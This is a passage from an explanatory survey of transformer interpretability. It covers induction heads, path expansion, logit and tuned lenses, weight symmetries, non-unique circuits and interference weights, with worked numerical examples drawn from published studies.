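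They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict such text, but the heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current token, as the weights predicted. Attention patterns alone would have explained less, because they show that the first head attends to the previous token but not what the second head does with the result.

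A software bug had affected the original paper's diagram of composition between heads, and the circuit turned out to be less simple than the paper reported. In the corrected version, the previous-token head is still important, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues report that large models also form many induction heads, built around the same K-composition.

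### Counting the paths

With H heads in each of L layers, every layer contributes a factor with 1 + H terms, one for leaving the stream as it is and one for each head. The number of paths is therefore

(1 + H)^L

Two layers of 12 heads have 169 paths. Twelve layers of 12 heads, as in GPT-2 small without its MLPs, have 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³. Ninety-six layers of 96 heads, as in GPT-3, have about 5 × 10¹⁹⁰. These counts leave out the paths that determine the attention. In the two-layer model, the attention score of each second-layer head is a sum of 169 terms, because 13 paths lead to its query and 13 to its key.

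Most of these paths may be negligible. A head often uses only 64 or 128 dimensions of the residual stream, so in many pairs of heads, the first may write to a part that the second barely reads, which makes the product of their weights close to zero. A long path's contribution also shrinks with every step if each head's output is small. Ferrando and colleagues cite work that treats residual networks as collections of shallow networks, in which short paths account for much of the computation.

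But paths that are negligible individually can still matter together. Suppose a model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head's output is a twentieth the size of its input. The direct path has size 1.

| Heads on the path | Number of paths | Size of each | Total if all point the same way | Typical total if directions are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 0.05 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 9,504 | 0.0025 | 24 | 0.24 |
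| 3 | 380,160 | 0.000125 | 48 | 0.08 |

In one case, the paths through three heads outweigh everything shorter, and in the other they hardly matter.

Elhage and colleagues tested this possibility in their two-layer model by ablating whole groups of paths. They recorded the attention patterns on a text and kept them fixed in every later run. In the next run they left out the heads' contributions to the stream, leaving only the direct path, but saved what each head would have added. They then ran the model again with the saved values in place of the heads' new outputs, which restored the paths through one head but not those through two. The drop in prediction error between runs measures how much each length of path contributes. The paths through two heads added little, so the researchers could ignore them in this model, but they expected such paths to matter more in larger models.

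The test must be run on a text because the weights alone do not show which paths matter. Each path is multiplied by attention shares, which exist only for a particular input. A path with large weights contributes nothing if its heads never attend to the relevant tokens. Small weights can also be misleading, since a head may have a weight of zero for a token only because another head already performs the same function.

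### What makes the sum inexact

The softmax function makes the effect of one token depend on the others. Suppose a head gives one token a score of 2 and another a score of 0, so their shares of the attention are 0.88 and 0.12. If a third token with a score of 2 appears, the first token's share falls to 0.47. Its contribution to the output almost halves, although neither its embedding nor any weight has changed.

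MLPs are a larger obstacle, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Consider a neuron with two inputs. Let x measure whether the current word is "trade" and y whether the text is about economic policy, both from 0 to 1. The neuron's activation is

n = ReLU(x + y − 1)

and it adds 2n to the logit of "war". The path from x to the logit has weights 1 and 2, so their product is 2. The actual effect depends on y.

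| y | Product of the weights | Rise in the logit when x goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

No other fixed number would work in place of 2. Either input alone adds nothing to the logit and both together add 2, so no sum with one term for x and another for y can reproduce the neuron. The same happens with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. Weight tracing can still find what feeds into a neuron and what the neuron feeds into, but following a path through the neuron requires knowing the context.

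Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If a head writes 1 unit into a stream of size 10, the next block receives 0.1. If another component doubles the stream's size, the next block receives only 0.05 from that head. Ferrando and colleagues note that normalisation can be merged into the neighbouring weights only if this divisor is constant. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a weighting of the paths that changes with the input, which makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different layers.

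*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes all of these terms to get an exact linear description of modern models, but each description holds for only one input.

### The logit lens

The logit lens avoids counting paths by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network. For a residual stream h at some layer, it computes

logits = W_U norm(h)

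where norm is the model's final layer normalisation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the method using the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. In terms of path expansion, it keeps the paths that are complete at that layer and drops all those that pass through later heads. After layer 6 of an attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads, it keeps about 4.8 million of the 23 trillion paths.

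The logit lens's output is often readable. After the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", the leading prediction in GPT-2's middle layers was "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", and in later layers it was the correct "oregressive". The lens can also reveal a step that never appears in the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model of undisclosed size. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the lens showed first "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers.

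The logit lens is not guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate the residual stream differently at every layer without changing its outputs, and W_U would fit only the last rotation. As nostalgebraist points out, transformers are unlikely to do this because each block only adds to the residual stream. The format still drifts between layers, and on the question about Mars, the logit lens gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until more than halfway through the network.

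The logit lens can also mislead about when a model has recognised a pattern, because a reading at one position does not show what the model has stored at another. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 was given a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". It correctly predicted "plasma", but the word did not reach the top of the lens until the last few layers. "Plasma" had remained unusually visible at the position where it first occurred, so a later layer could still copy it. Its late appearance therefore does not show that GPT-2 had lost the word and noticed the repetition only at the end.

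The logit lens hardly works in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess was often just the input token in more than half the layers. OPT-125M is less than a tenth the size of the GPT-2 model on which the logit lens worked well, so the fault is not limited to large models.

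Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens is biased toward some tokens regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction over many texts differed from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. A token's probability may therefore rise from layer to layer only because the lens's bias against it shrinks.

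### Lenses that correct for later layers

To reduce these problems, Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix A and a vector b for each layer to match the model's final output, then applied the logit lens to Ah + b instead of h. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calculates that this "tuned lens" has d² + d trained numbers per layer for a stream of d dimensions. It was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the output better at every layer.

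A method can predict a model's output without revealing the steps that lead to it. On the question about Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward (with the last layer numbered 100) and ranked "Mars" lower. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. That might help explain why common words dominate the tuned lens's guesses in early layers, as *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports for other models.

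Gurnee and colleagues instead use a matrix J that describes how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. They do not train J to predict anything. Their lens multiplies h by J before applying the unembedding, so the logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. Their lens recovered known intermediate steps more often than the other two lenses on all six kinds of prompt tested. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest on questions like the one about Mars, and they still call the logit lens very useful in practice.

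An average can't capture how a neuron's effect changes with context, as in the ReLU example. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes the activation through the model's remaining layers but blocks attention to every other position, so whatever appears in the output must come from that activation. On most of the 18 language models tested (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), this recovered more of the target concepts than the linear lenses did, and usually from earlier layers. But a model cut off from its context is in an unusual state, so the method shows what the layers can extract from an activation, which may differ from what they extract in normal use.

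None of these readings shows that the model uses what the lens displays. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never ranks high. For example, *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports vectors that steer models towards a task even though the logit lens does not reveal the task.

### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

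Vocabulary projection, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to describe features, applies the unembedding to a unit's output weights instead of to activations, so it needs no input text. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that single neurons often promote related words, such as "press", "news" and "media". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a framework that extends this approach to all of a model's weights.

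A projection can be unreadable even when the unit has a clear role. Gurnee and colleagues projected the directions of sparse autoencoder features in Sonnet 4.5 onto the vocabulary, using J as well as the unembedding. A feature for numerical limits and ranges gave "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish "lím". A feature that activates on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation gave words unrelated to citations or numbers. Even in the best layers, only about 15 percent of features had a projection concentrated on a few tokens, not counting features that simply promote the next word.

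Someone who had only the projection of the page-range feature might dismiss it as meaningless or see a coincidental theme in its top tokens. The feature may affect the output through later neurons and heads rather than directly. A researcher can look for these units by computing the virtual weights between them and the feature, but some large virtual weights exist only because features share dimensions.

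## Different weights and circuits behind the same behaviour

Weight tracing has to multiply an attention head's matrices together before interpreting them, because infinitely many combinations of the individual matrices produce the same model output.

### One head, many sets of weights

An attention head uses its value and output matrices only through the product W_O W_V. Take any invertible matrix M and replace the two matrices with

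W_V′ = M W_V and W_O′ = W_O M⁻¹

Replacing W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged, because the new product, W_O M⁻¹ M W_V, equals W_O W_V. For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, one for politics and one for sport, and M has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 2). The table lists each matrix's rows.

| | Original | After inserting M |
|---|---|---|
| W_V | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1), (3, 2) |
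| W_O | (3, 0), (0, 1) | (6, −3), (−3, 2) |
| W_O W_V | (3, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 0), (0, 1) |

All eight entries of the two matrices have changed, but their product shows that the head still triples politics and copies sport. Someone who read only W_V would think that the head kept politics and sport apart before the change and mixes them now.

The query and key matrices have the same freedom in a basic transformer. Many newer models encode token order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys and so rule out most choices of M for these two matrices. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that simple rescaling still works for them, and that rotary embeddings don't restrict the value and output matrices at all. Rescaling also changes the gradients with respect to the weights, so ranking heads by gradient size can give different results for two copies of a model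 that differ only in scaling.

In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved that two basic attention blocks compute the same function only if they differ at most in the order of their heads and in matrices like M. The proof assumes conditions that randomly initialised weights normally meet. The QK and OV products therefore contain everything about the block that affects its output. Their entries still depend on the axes of the residual stream, which are also arbitrary. The token-to-token tables that Elhage and colleagues read avoid this problem because rotating the stream doesn't change them.

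The weights of MLP neurons can also vary without changing the network's behaviour, but in a more limited way. If we double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, its activation doubles but its effect stays the same. A neuron with an activation of 10 therefore does not necessarily have a larger effect than another with an activation of 5.

Such symmetries account for much of the apparent difference between separately trained models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, mixed the weights of pairs of Pythia models in varying proportions. At the worst proportion, the mixture's prediction loss exceeded the pair's average loss by 6.28 for the 160-million-parameter models and 4.60 for the 1-billion-parameter models. They then searched for symmetry transformations, which leave each model's outputs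 unchanged, that would make the mixtures work. These cut the excess loss to 0.18 and 0.23, whereas matching similar weights had hardly helped. Two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters aligned much less well, either because they differ in more than symmetry or because the search missed the right transformation.

### Matching brackets

Two models related by these symmetries have identical attention patterns, but other models can solve the same task with very different ones. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this for Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets. After "[", the next token may be "]" or a new opening bracket, but not ")". The textbook method puts each opening bracket on top of a stack and removes it when its partner arrives, so the top of the stack is always the last unmatched bracket. Earlier researchers had found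 attention heads that attend to the last unmatched bracket, which looks like a transformer's version of a stack.

Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Let o and c be the first-layer vectors of an opening bracket and its partner, and let q and q′ be those of any two closing brackets from which the second layer might attend. Apart from some technical conditions, a model that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy

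(o − c)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (q − q′) = 0

The balance condition requires the gap between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner to be the same whichever closing bracket the model is reading.

The balance condition matters because it lets the model cancel completed pairs, which should have no influence on later predictions. If each pair left something behind, the remainders from a thousand copies of "()" after a "[" would add up. Layer normalisation would then shrink the contribution of the "[" to almost nothing, and the model could not predict which bracket to close. If the gap between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner is always a, the opening bracket always gets eᵃ times as much attention. The model can then give the partner a value vector that is −eᵃ times the opening bracket's, so that the two contributions add up to zero.

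Many attention patterns meet this condition, including uniform attention, in which a head attends equally to every token so far. All scores are then zero, so every gap is zero, and a closing bracket only has to contribute the exact opposite of its partner. If v stands for the contribution of an opening bracket, the head's output for "[" is proportional to

v_[ + v_( − v_( + v_( − v_( = v_[

Only the unmatched bracket's contribution remains. When several brackets are unmatched, the contribution from each type and depth has its own direction, and the MLP uses the current depth to pick out the last unmatched bracket. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed at uniform, which reached more than 99 percent accuracy. Their attention maps contain no information about the nesting, which the models handle through their value vectors and MLPs.

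### What a single component can reveal

A single weight matrix is no better as evidence. Wen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large transformer with random weights can be made to approximate any given smaller transformer just by pruning it, which here means setting some of its weights to zero. Half of the large network's layers only have to pass their input along, and these layers can be at any depth. So for any single matrix, there are two ways to prune the network that give that matrix the same weights in both cases but make the network approximate different functions. A researcher who saw only this matrix couldn't tell which function the network computes.

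This is an existence proof for pruned random networks with a slightly modified layer normalisation, so training might still favour readable solutions. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on texts of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most did not have the stack-like pattern. The patterns also changed with the learning rate, position encoding and random starting weights.

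To measure the variation, they trained each design from 40 random starting points and summed the squared differences between each pair of attention maps on one text. The sum averaged 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random numbers. When they fixed the first layer to output only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24 for one choice of first-layer vectors. Training can therefore produce consistent attention patterns if the architecture leaves few options, though these patterns need not be stack-like.

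The balance condition was a better guide to performance. The standard models did much worse on texts of 400 to 500 brackets than on short texts, and models that violated the condition more tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing a prediction when balanced brackets were added before the text. This made the attention more balanced and improved accuracy on long texts.

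These experiments used tiny models and an artificial language. Wen and colleagues extend their theory to deeper models by noting that extra layers can pass their input along unchanged. This proves that deeper models have at least as many solutions, but not that training finds the unreadable ones. They criticize "myopic" methods, which look at one component at a time, but don't claim that transformers in general are uninterpretable. They say their criticism does not contradict work that traces a circuit through a particular model.

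### The dispute over attention maps

The debate over whether attention counts as explanation predates these results. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that it does not in *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Wen and colleagues report that Wiegreffe and Pinter found flaws in the earlier paper's experiments and arguments and called for theoretical work. They conclude that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, which researchers should specify for each task.

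Wen and colleagues also give an example of a readable but misleading pattern. They trained a four-layer transformer to copy strings of brackets, which it did with more than 96 percent accuracy. One layer attended to closing brackets and another to a particular bracket type. Neither pattern is related to copying, which the model can do without attention because the residual stream already contains the current token.

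### Counting the circuits in a small network

Tracing a whole circuit avoids the problem of looking at one component, but there may be several circuits to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true. They tried deleting every possible combination of parts from this network and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on all their test data.

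They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept every interpretation consistent with the neuron's activations. This gave an average of about 536 explanations per circuit and 45,543 in total. The explanations can differ on how the network computes XOR. For example, it could compute "A or B" and "A and B" and check that only the first is true, or compute "A but not B" and "B but not A" and check whether either is true.

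The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that implement it. To test a match, Méloux and colleagues replaced the chosen neurons' activations with their values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed the test perfectly, in a total of 159 different places in the network.

The counts are somewhat inflated because circuits that differ by one dispensable connection are counted separately. But the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models are much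 larger than these networks but also have far more to learn, so it is unclear from these results whether their explanations are more or less ambiguous.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

### Several circuits in a language model

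Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2 small, using the same recipient-naming task as Munigety. Their circuits consist of connections between heads and MLP blocks, and they tested each circuit with all other connections set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalizing any reuse of the first circuit's connections.

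| Circuit | Connections | Share of all connections | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 3.56% | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 3.97% | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 connections, though this is about twice the 46 expected for two random sets of these sizes. Each circuit solves the task alone, and the rest of the model does no better than guessing between the two names, so each looks both sufficient and necessary. Yet removing A leaves more than 90 percent of B in the model. Failure after removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence that it was the only circuit for the task.

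Chen and colleagues distinguish the alternative circuits from the backup heads that earlier researchers found in GPT-2, which stay mostly inactive until someone ablates the main heads. They think the alternative circuits coexist in normal operation. That is harder to establish, because the search chooses among about 32,000 connections to make the task work. Wen and colleagues' theorem shows that selection alone can produce a function even in a random network, so A or B might be a working path that the intact model rarely uses. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of those connections.

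Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, as in "A B C D … A B C", and the extractions used tokens of different frequencies. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had some connections of their own. But connections found with one group of tokens generally helped with the others too, which suggests that the models don't handle rare tokens separately. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

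Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two rules, but they could still have missed very small differences, or differences between features inside a single head. The result is also compatible with Chen and colleagues' two circuits, since repeated searches may keep finding the same core until a penalty steers them away from it.

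### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent from physics, since they describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar pragmatic position.

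Whether finding one circuit is enough depends on the goal. A researcher who wants to change GPT-2's answer may need only one circuit that works. But if a company removes the circuit for a dangerous skill and says that the skill is gone, the claim is false if another circuit can take over. The company would therefore have to search for other circuits that can produce the skill.

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not yield a unique explanation in their networks. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. If the network really has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions instead of its usual remedy of restricting the allowed explanations.

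Other criteria concern stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing examples with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the top 5 percent of connections for variants of the same task and found average Jaccard overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction, keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the others. They also advise keeping only the selected connections during a test. Many researchers instead keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, a practice that raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

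A circuit should be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the question-answering benchmark ARC, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks. Two tasks that share a head therefore do not necessarily share an algorithm.

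## Large weights that do nothing or do harm

Researchers can compute a virtual weight exactly from the model's matrices, but a large virtual weight can still contribute nothing useful on any text. This is a problem for weight tracing because researchers usually start with a unit's largest weights to find out what it connects to.

### Interference between three features

Suppose a network has to pass French text, computer code and dates through a residual stream with only two dimensions, and then read out the strength of each. It uses the three directions from the earlier example, which lie at 120 degrees to one another. Let W be the matrix with these directions as its columns, and let x list the strengths of the three features. The network writes Wx to the stream and reads out

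y = ReLU(WᵀW x)

The matrix U = WᵀW contains the virtual weight from every feature to every output.

| | From French | From code | From dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| French output | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Code output | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| Dates output | −½ | −½ | 1 |

The task needs a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, because the amount of code in a text should not change the output for French. Three directions in a plane cannot produce this matrix, because it has rank 3 and a product that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2.

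As in the earlier example, ReLU makes the output exactly right when only one feature is present, so someone who tested the network on one feature at a time would never notice the six weights of −½. When French and code occur together, each comes out at half strength, because the weight of −½ from the other feature cancels half of its own value of 1. Deleting the weight from code to French would raise the French output to the correct value of 1. The deletion would change nothing on texts with only one of the three features, so the weight never helps and sometimes does harm.

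*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes weight superposition, in which features share dimensions and so the weights between them must too. Interference weights are the virtual weights that exist because of this sharing and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Dot products between features can also be positive. If five features sit at the corners of a regular pentagon, each has a dot product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. ReLU doesn't remove the 0.31, so one active feature would also produce weak outputs for its neighbours. The network can remove these by subtracting 0.31 from every output, but this lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.69.

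### Two definitions and a test with a second network

Olah and colleagues trained networks of this kind to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. They describe their results as preliminary and give two definitions of interference. One compares the network's virtual weights with those of an ideal network that has enough room for every feature:

U = U_ideal + U_interference

In the three-feature example, U_ideal contains the 1s and U_interference contains the six entries of −½. The other definition looks at the loss, which is the network's average error on its task. A researcher sets a single virtual weight to zero and measures

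ΔL(U_ij) = loss without U_ij − loss with U_ij

If the loss clearly rises, the weight is useful. If it falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a weight should ideally be 1 but is 0.7 in the trained network. Compared with the ideal, the missing 0.3 is interference. Under the loss definition, the whole weight is useful because removing it would raise the loss. Both definitions take a lot of compute to apply to a large model, since they require training or testing a separate weight for every pair of features.

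Training a second network with different random starting weights and data gives an easier clue. When Olah and colleagues plotted one network's virtual weights against the other's, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights were unrelated. After longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly. The interference weights became more regular but still didn't match. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen a similar pattern in the weights from features to logits in one-layer language models. To compare language models this way, a researcher first has to match one model's features to the other's, because the features aren't known in advance as they are in a toy network.

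### Why ignoring small weights fails

Ignoring every weight below some size removes interference only if the interference weights are smaller than the useful ones. This works in the three-feature example, where the useful weights are twice as large as the others. It fails for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Anthropic researchers found this feature in a one-layer language model, and its useful and interference weights overlap in size.

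To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues changed the task. Their new network had to compute

y = ReLU(A x + v)

where the useful weights in A were spread between 0 and 1 and v was a small negative constant. They squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions. Two random directions in 16 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.25, so a useful weight of 0.1 can easily be smaller than an interference weight. Any cut-off will then discard some useful weights or keep some interference.

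Olah and colleagues also tried to pick out the useful weights with easily computed measures, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. These measures looked more promising when the team judged them by how much the selected weights reduce the loss than by how many useful weights they found, because missing a useful weight matters little if its contribution is tiny.

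### From "IN" to "utions"

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson apply the loss definition to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and computer code. The model has four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no layer normalisation, so products of its weights are exact.

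To avoid polysemantic neurons, they described the MLP block with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the block's output from its input. An error term accounted for whatever the transcoder missed. They then calculated every virtual weight between the 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 transcoder features and 4,096 logits.

| Virtual weights | Number |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit, directly | 21 million |
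| Token or position to feature, directly | 21 million |
| Feature to logit | 17 million |
| Token or position to logit, through a head | 84 million |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | 84 million |
| Attention scores between pairs of tokens or positions | 105 million |

The total is 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters in the original model. Every pair has its own weight, although the original model has to pass all these connections through the same 256 dimensions.

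In one of the texts, the model predicts the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after "IN", although "E" is not the top token for any of the three paths to the logits. The direct path contributes most to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

The direct path combines the current token with its position. Ignoring position, the largest of the 4,096 direct weights from the token "IN" leads to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. If training could have adjusted each virtual weight separately, nothing would have pushed this one to be large. A badly chosen feature cannot explain the weight, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

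### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. If a lists the weight's contributions to all the logits and p lists the output probabilities, then

effectiveness = ½ · average over texts of Var_p(a)

where Var_p is the variance with each token weighted by its probability. A weight that raised every logit equally would have an effectiveness of zero, because softmax would return the same probabilities as before. For a weight w that leads from a unit with activation s to a single logit, the formula becomes

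effectiveness = ½ w² · average of s² p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of that one token. If the model never considers the token plausible, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and even a large weight is ineffective.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. For a single logit, the rise on one prediction is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · [1 if the token really comes next, otherwise 0]

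This example uses two weights whose source has an activation of 1. The results are in nats, a unit of prediction error equal to about 1.44 bits.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of its token | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Effectiveness | 0.5 | 0.0008 |
| Rise in loss without it, if the token comes next | 1.43 | 4.00 |
| Rise in loss without it, if another token comes next | −0.57 | −0.0001 |

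B is twice as large as A but about 600 times less effective. A helps on balance if its token comes next more than 28 percent of the time. If B's token never comes next, as with "utions" after "IN", only the last row applies, and B slightly harms every prediction.

The actual weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted these weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the others near the top were also plausible continuations in capitals.

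Large weights can also be informative. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the first bytes of Chinese characters, which are separate tokens in this vocabulary. Its most negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". These large weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list, so a researcher who read only the raw weights would have understood this feature correctly.

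The raw weights of another feature are much less informative. The feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

### How many weights remain

In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six groups, the weights with the largest effects were all helpful. In each group, the largest helpful effect was at least ten times the largest harmful one. Moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the smallest were close to zero.

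Turner, Wu and Batson then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective.

| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability. Removing 85 percent of the virtual weights therefore loses only about 1.4 percent of the model's improvement over uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level of removal. But the remaining 50 million weights are still about 17 times as many as the original model's parameters. When only 1 percent remained, close to the original number of parameters, the model predicted much worse.

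A better score might not help much, because so many of the weights are useful. In another sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness, 12.7 percent never had any effect, and the remaining 40 percent or so were harmful on average. Many of these averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, even after measurements on a billion tokens. Even a one-layer model has tens of millions of clearly helpful weights to interpret.

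A researcher who is willing to lose some of the small contributions can focus on fewer weights. About 2.4 percent of the weights in the sample accounted for 90 percent of the total benefit, and 13.6 percent accounted for 99 percent. There were nearly as many harmful weights as helpful ones, but their total harm was about a thirteenth of the total benefit. These figures come from removing one weight at a time, so they don't show the effect of removing many at once.

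The mix of weights may also depend on how long a model trains. This model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and the tests did not include a fully trained version.

Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that so many weights remain because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. Suppose a model has a general rule that tokens which end words lead to tokens which begin them. Writing this rule in terms of single tokens takes a separate weight for every pair, while one weight would be enough if the units were the two groups.

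### Bringing correlation back in

Effectiveness is too expensive to calculate for every kind of weight in a large model. Anthropic researchers had earlier used two cheaper scores that multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. Let V be the virtual weight, s the activation of the source feature and t the activation of the target. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is

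ERA = V · average of (s if t is active, otherwise 0)

and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

TWERA = V · average of (s · t) / average of t

Suppose each feature has an activation of either 0 or 1, and a feature for French text has the following weights to other features.

| Target feature | Weight | Target active | Both active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French word endings | 0.5 | 2% of tokens | 1% | 0.005 | 0.25 |
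| Java import statements | 2 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| The English word "the" | −3 | 5% | never | 0 | 0 |

The raw weights would rank Java import statements far above French word endings. ERA and TWERA both reverse that order, because French text and Java import statements seldom occur together. ERA also gives higher scores to common targets, since a rare feature can't often be active at the same time as another feature. TWERA corrects for this by dividing by the target's average activation.

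Another experiment by Olah and colleagues suggests why this kind of filter should work. They trained a toy network on two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. Interference between features that never occur together does no harm during training, so training doesn't keep it small. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of undisclosed size, Anthropic researchers found many virtual weights whose two features were never active together in millions of tokens.

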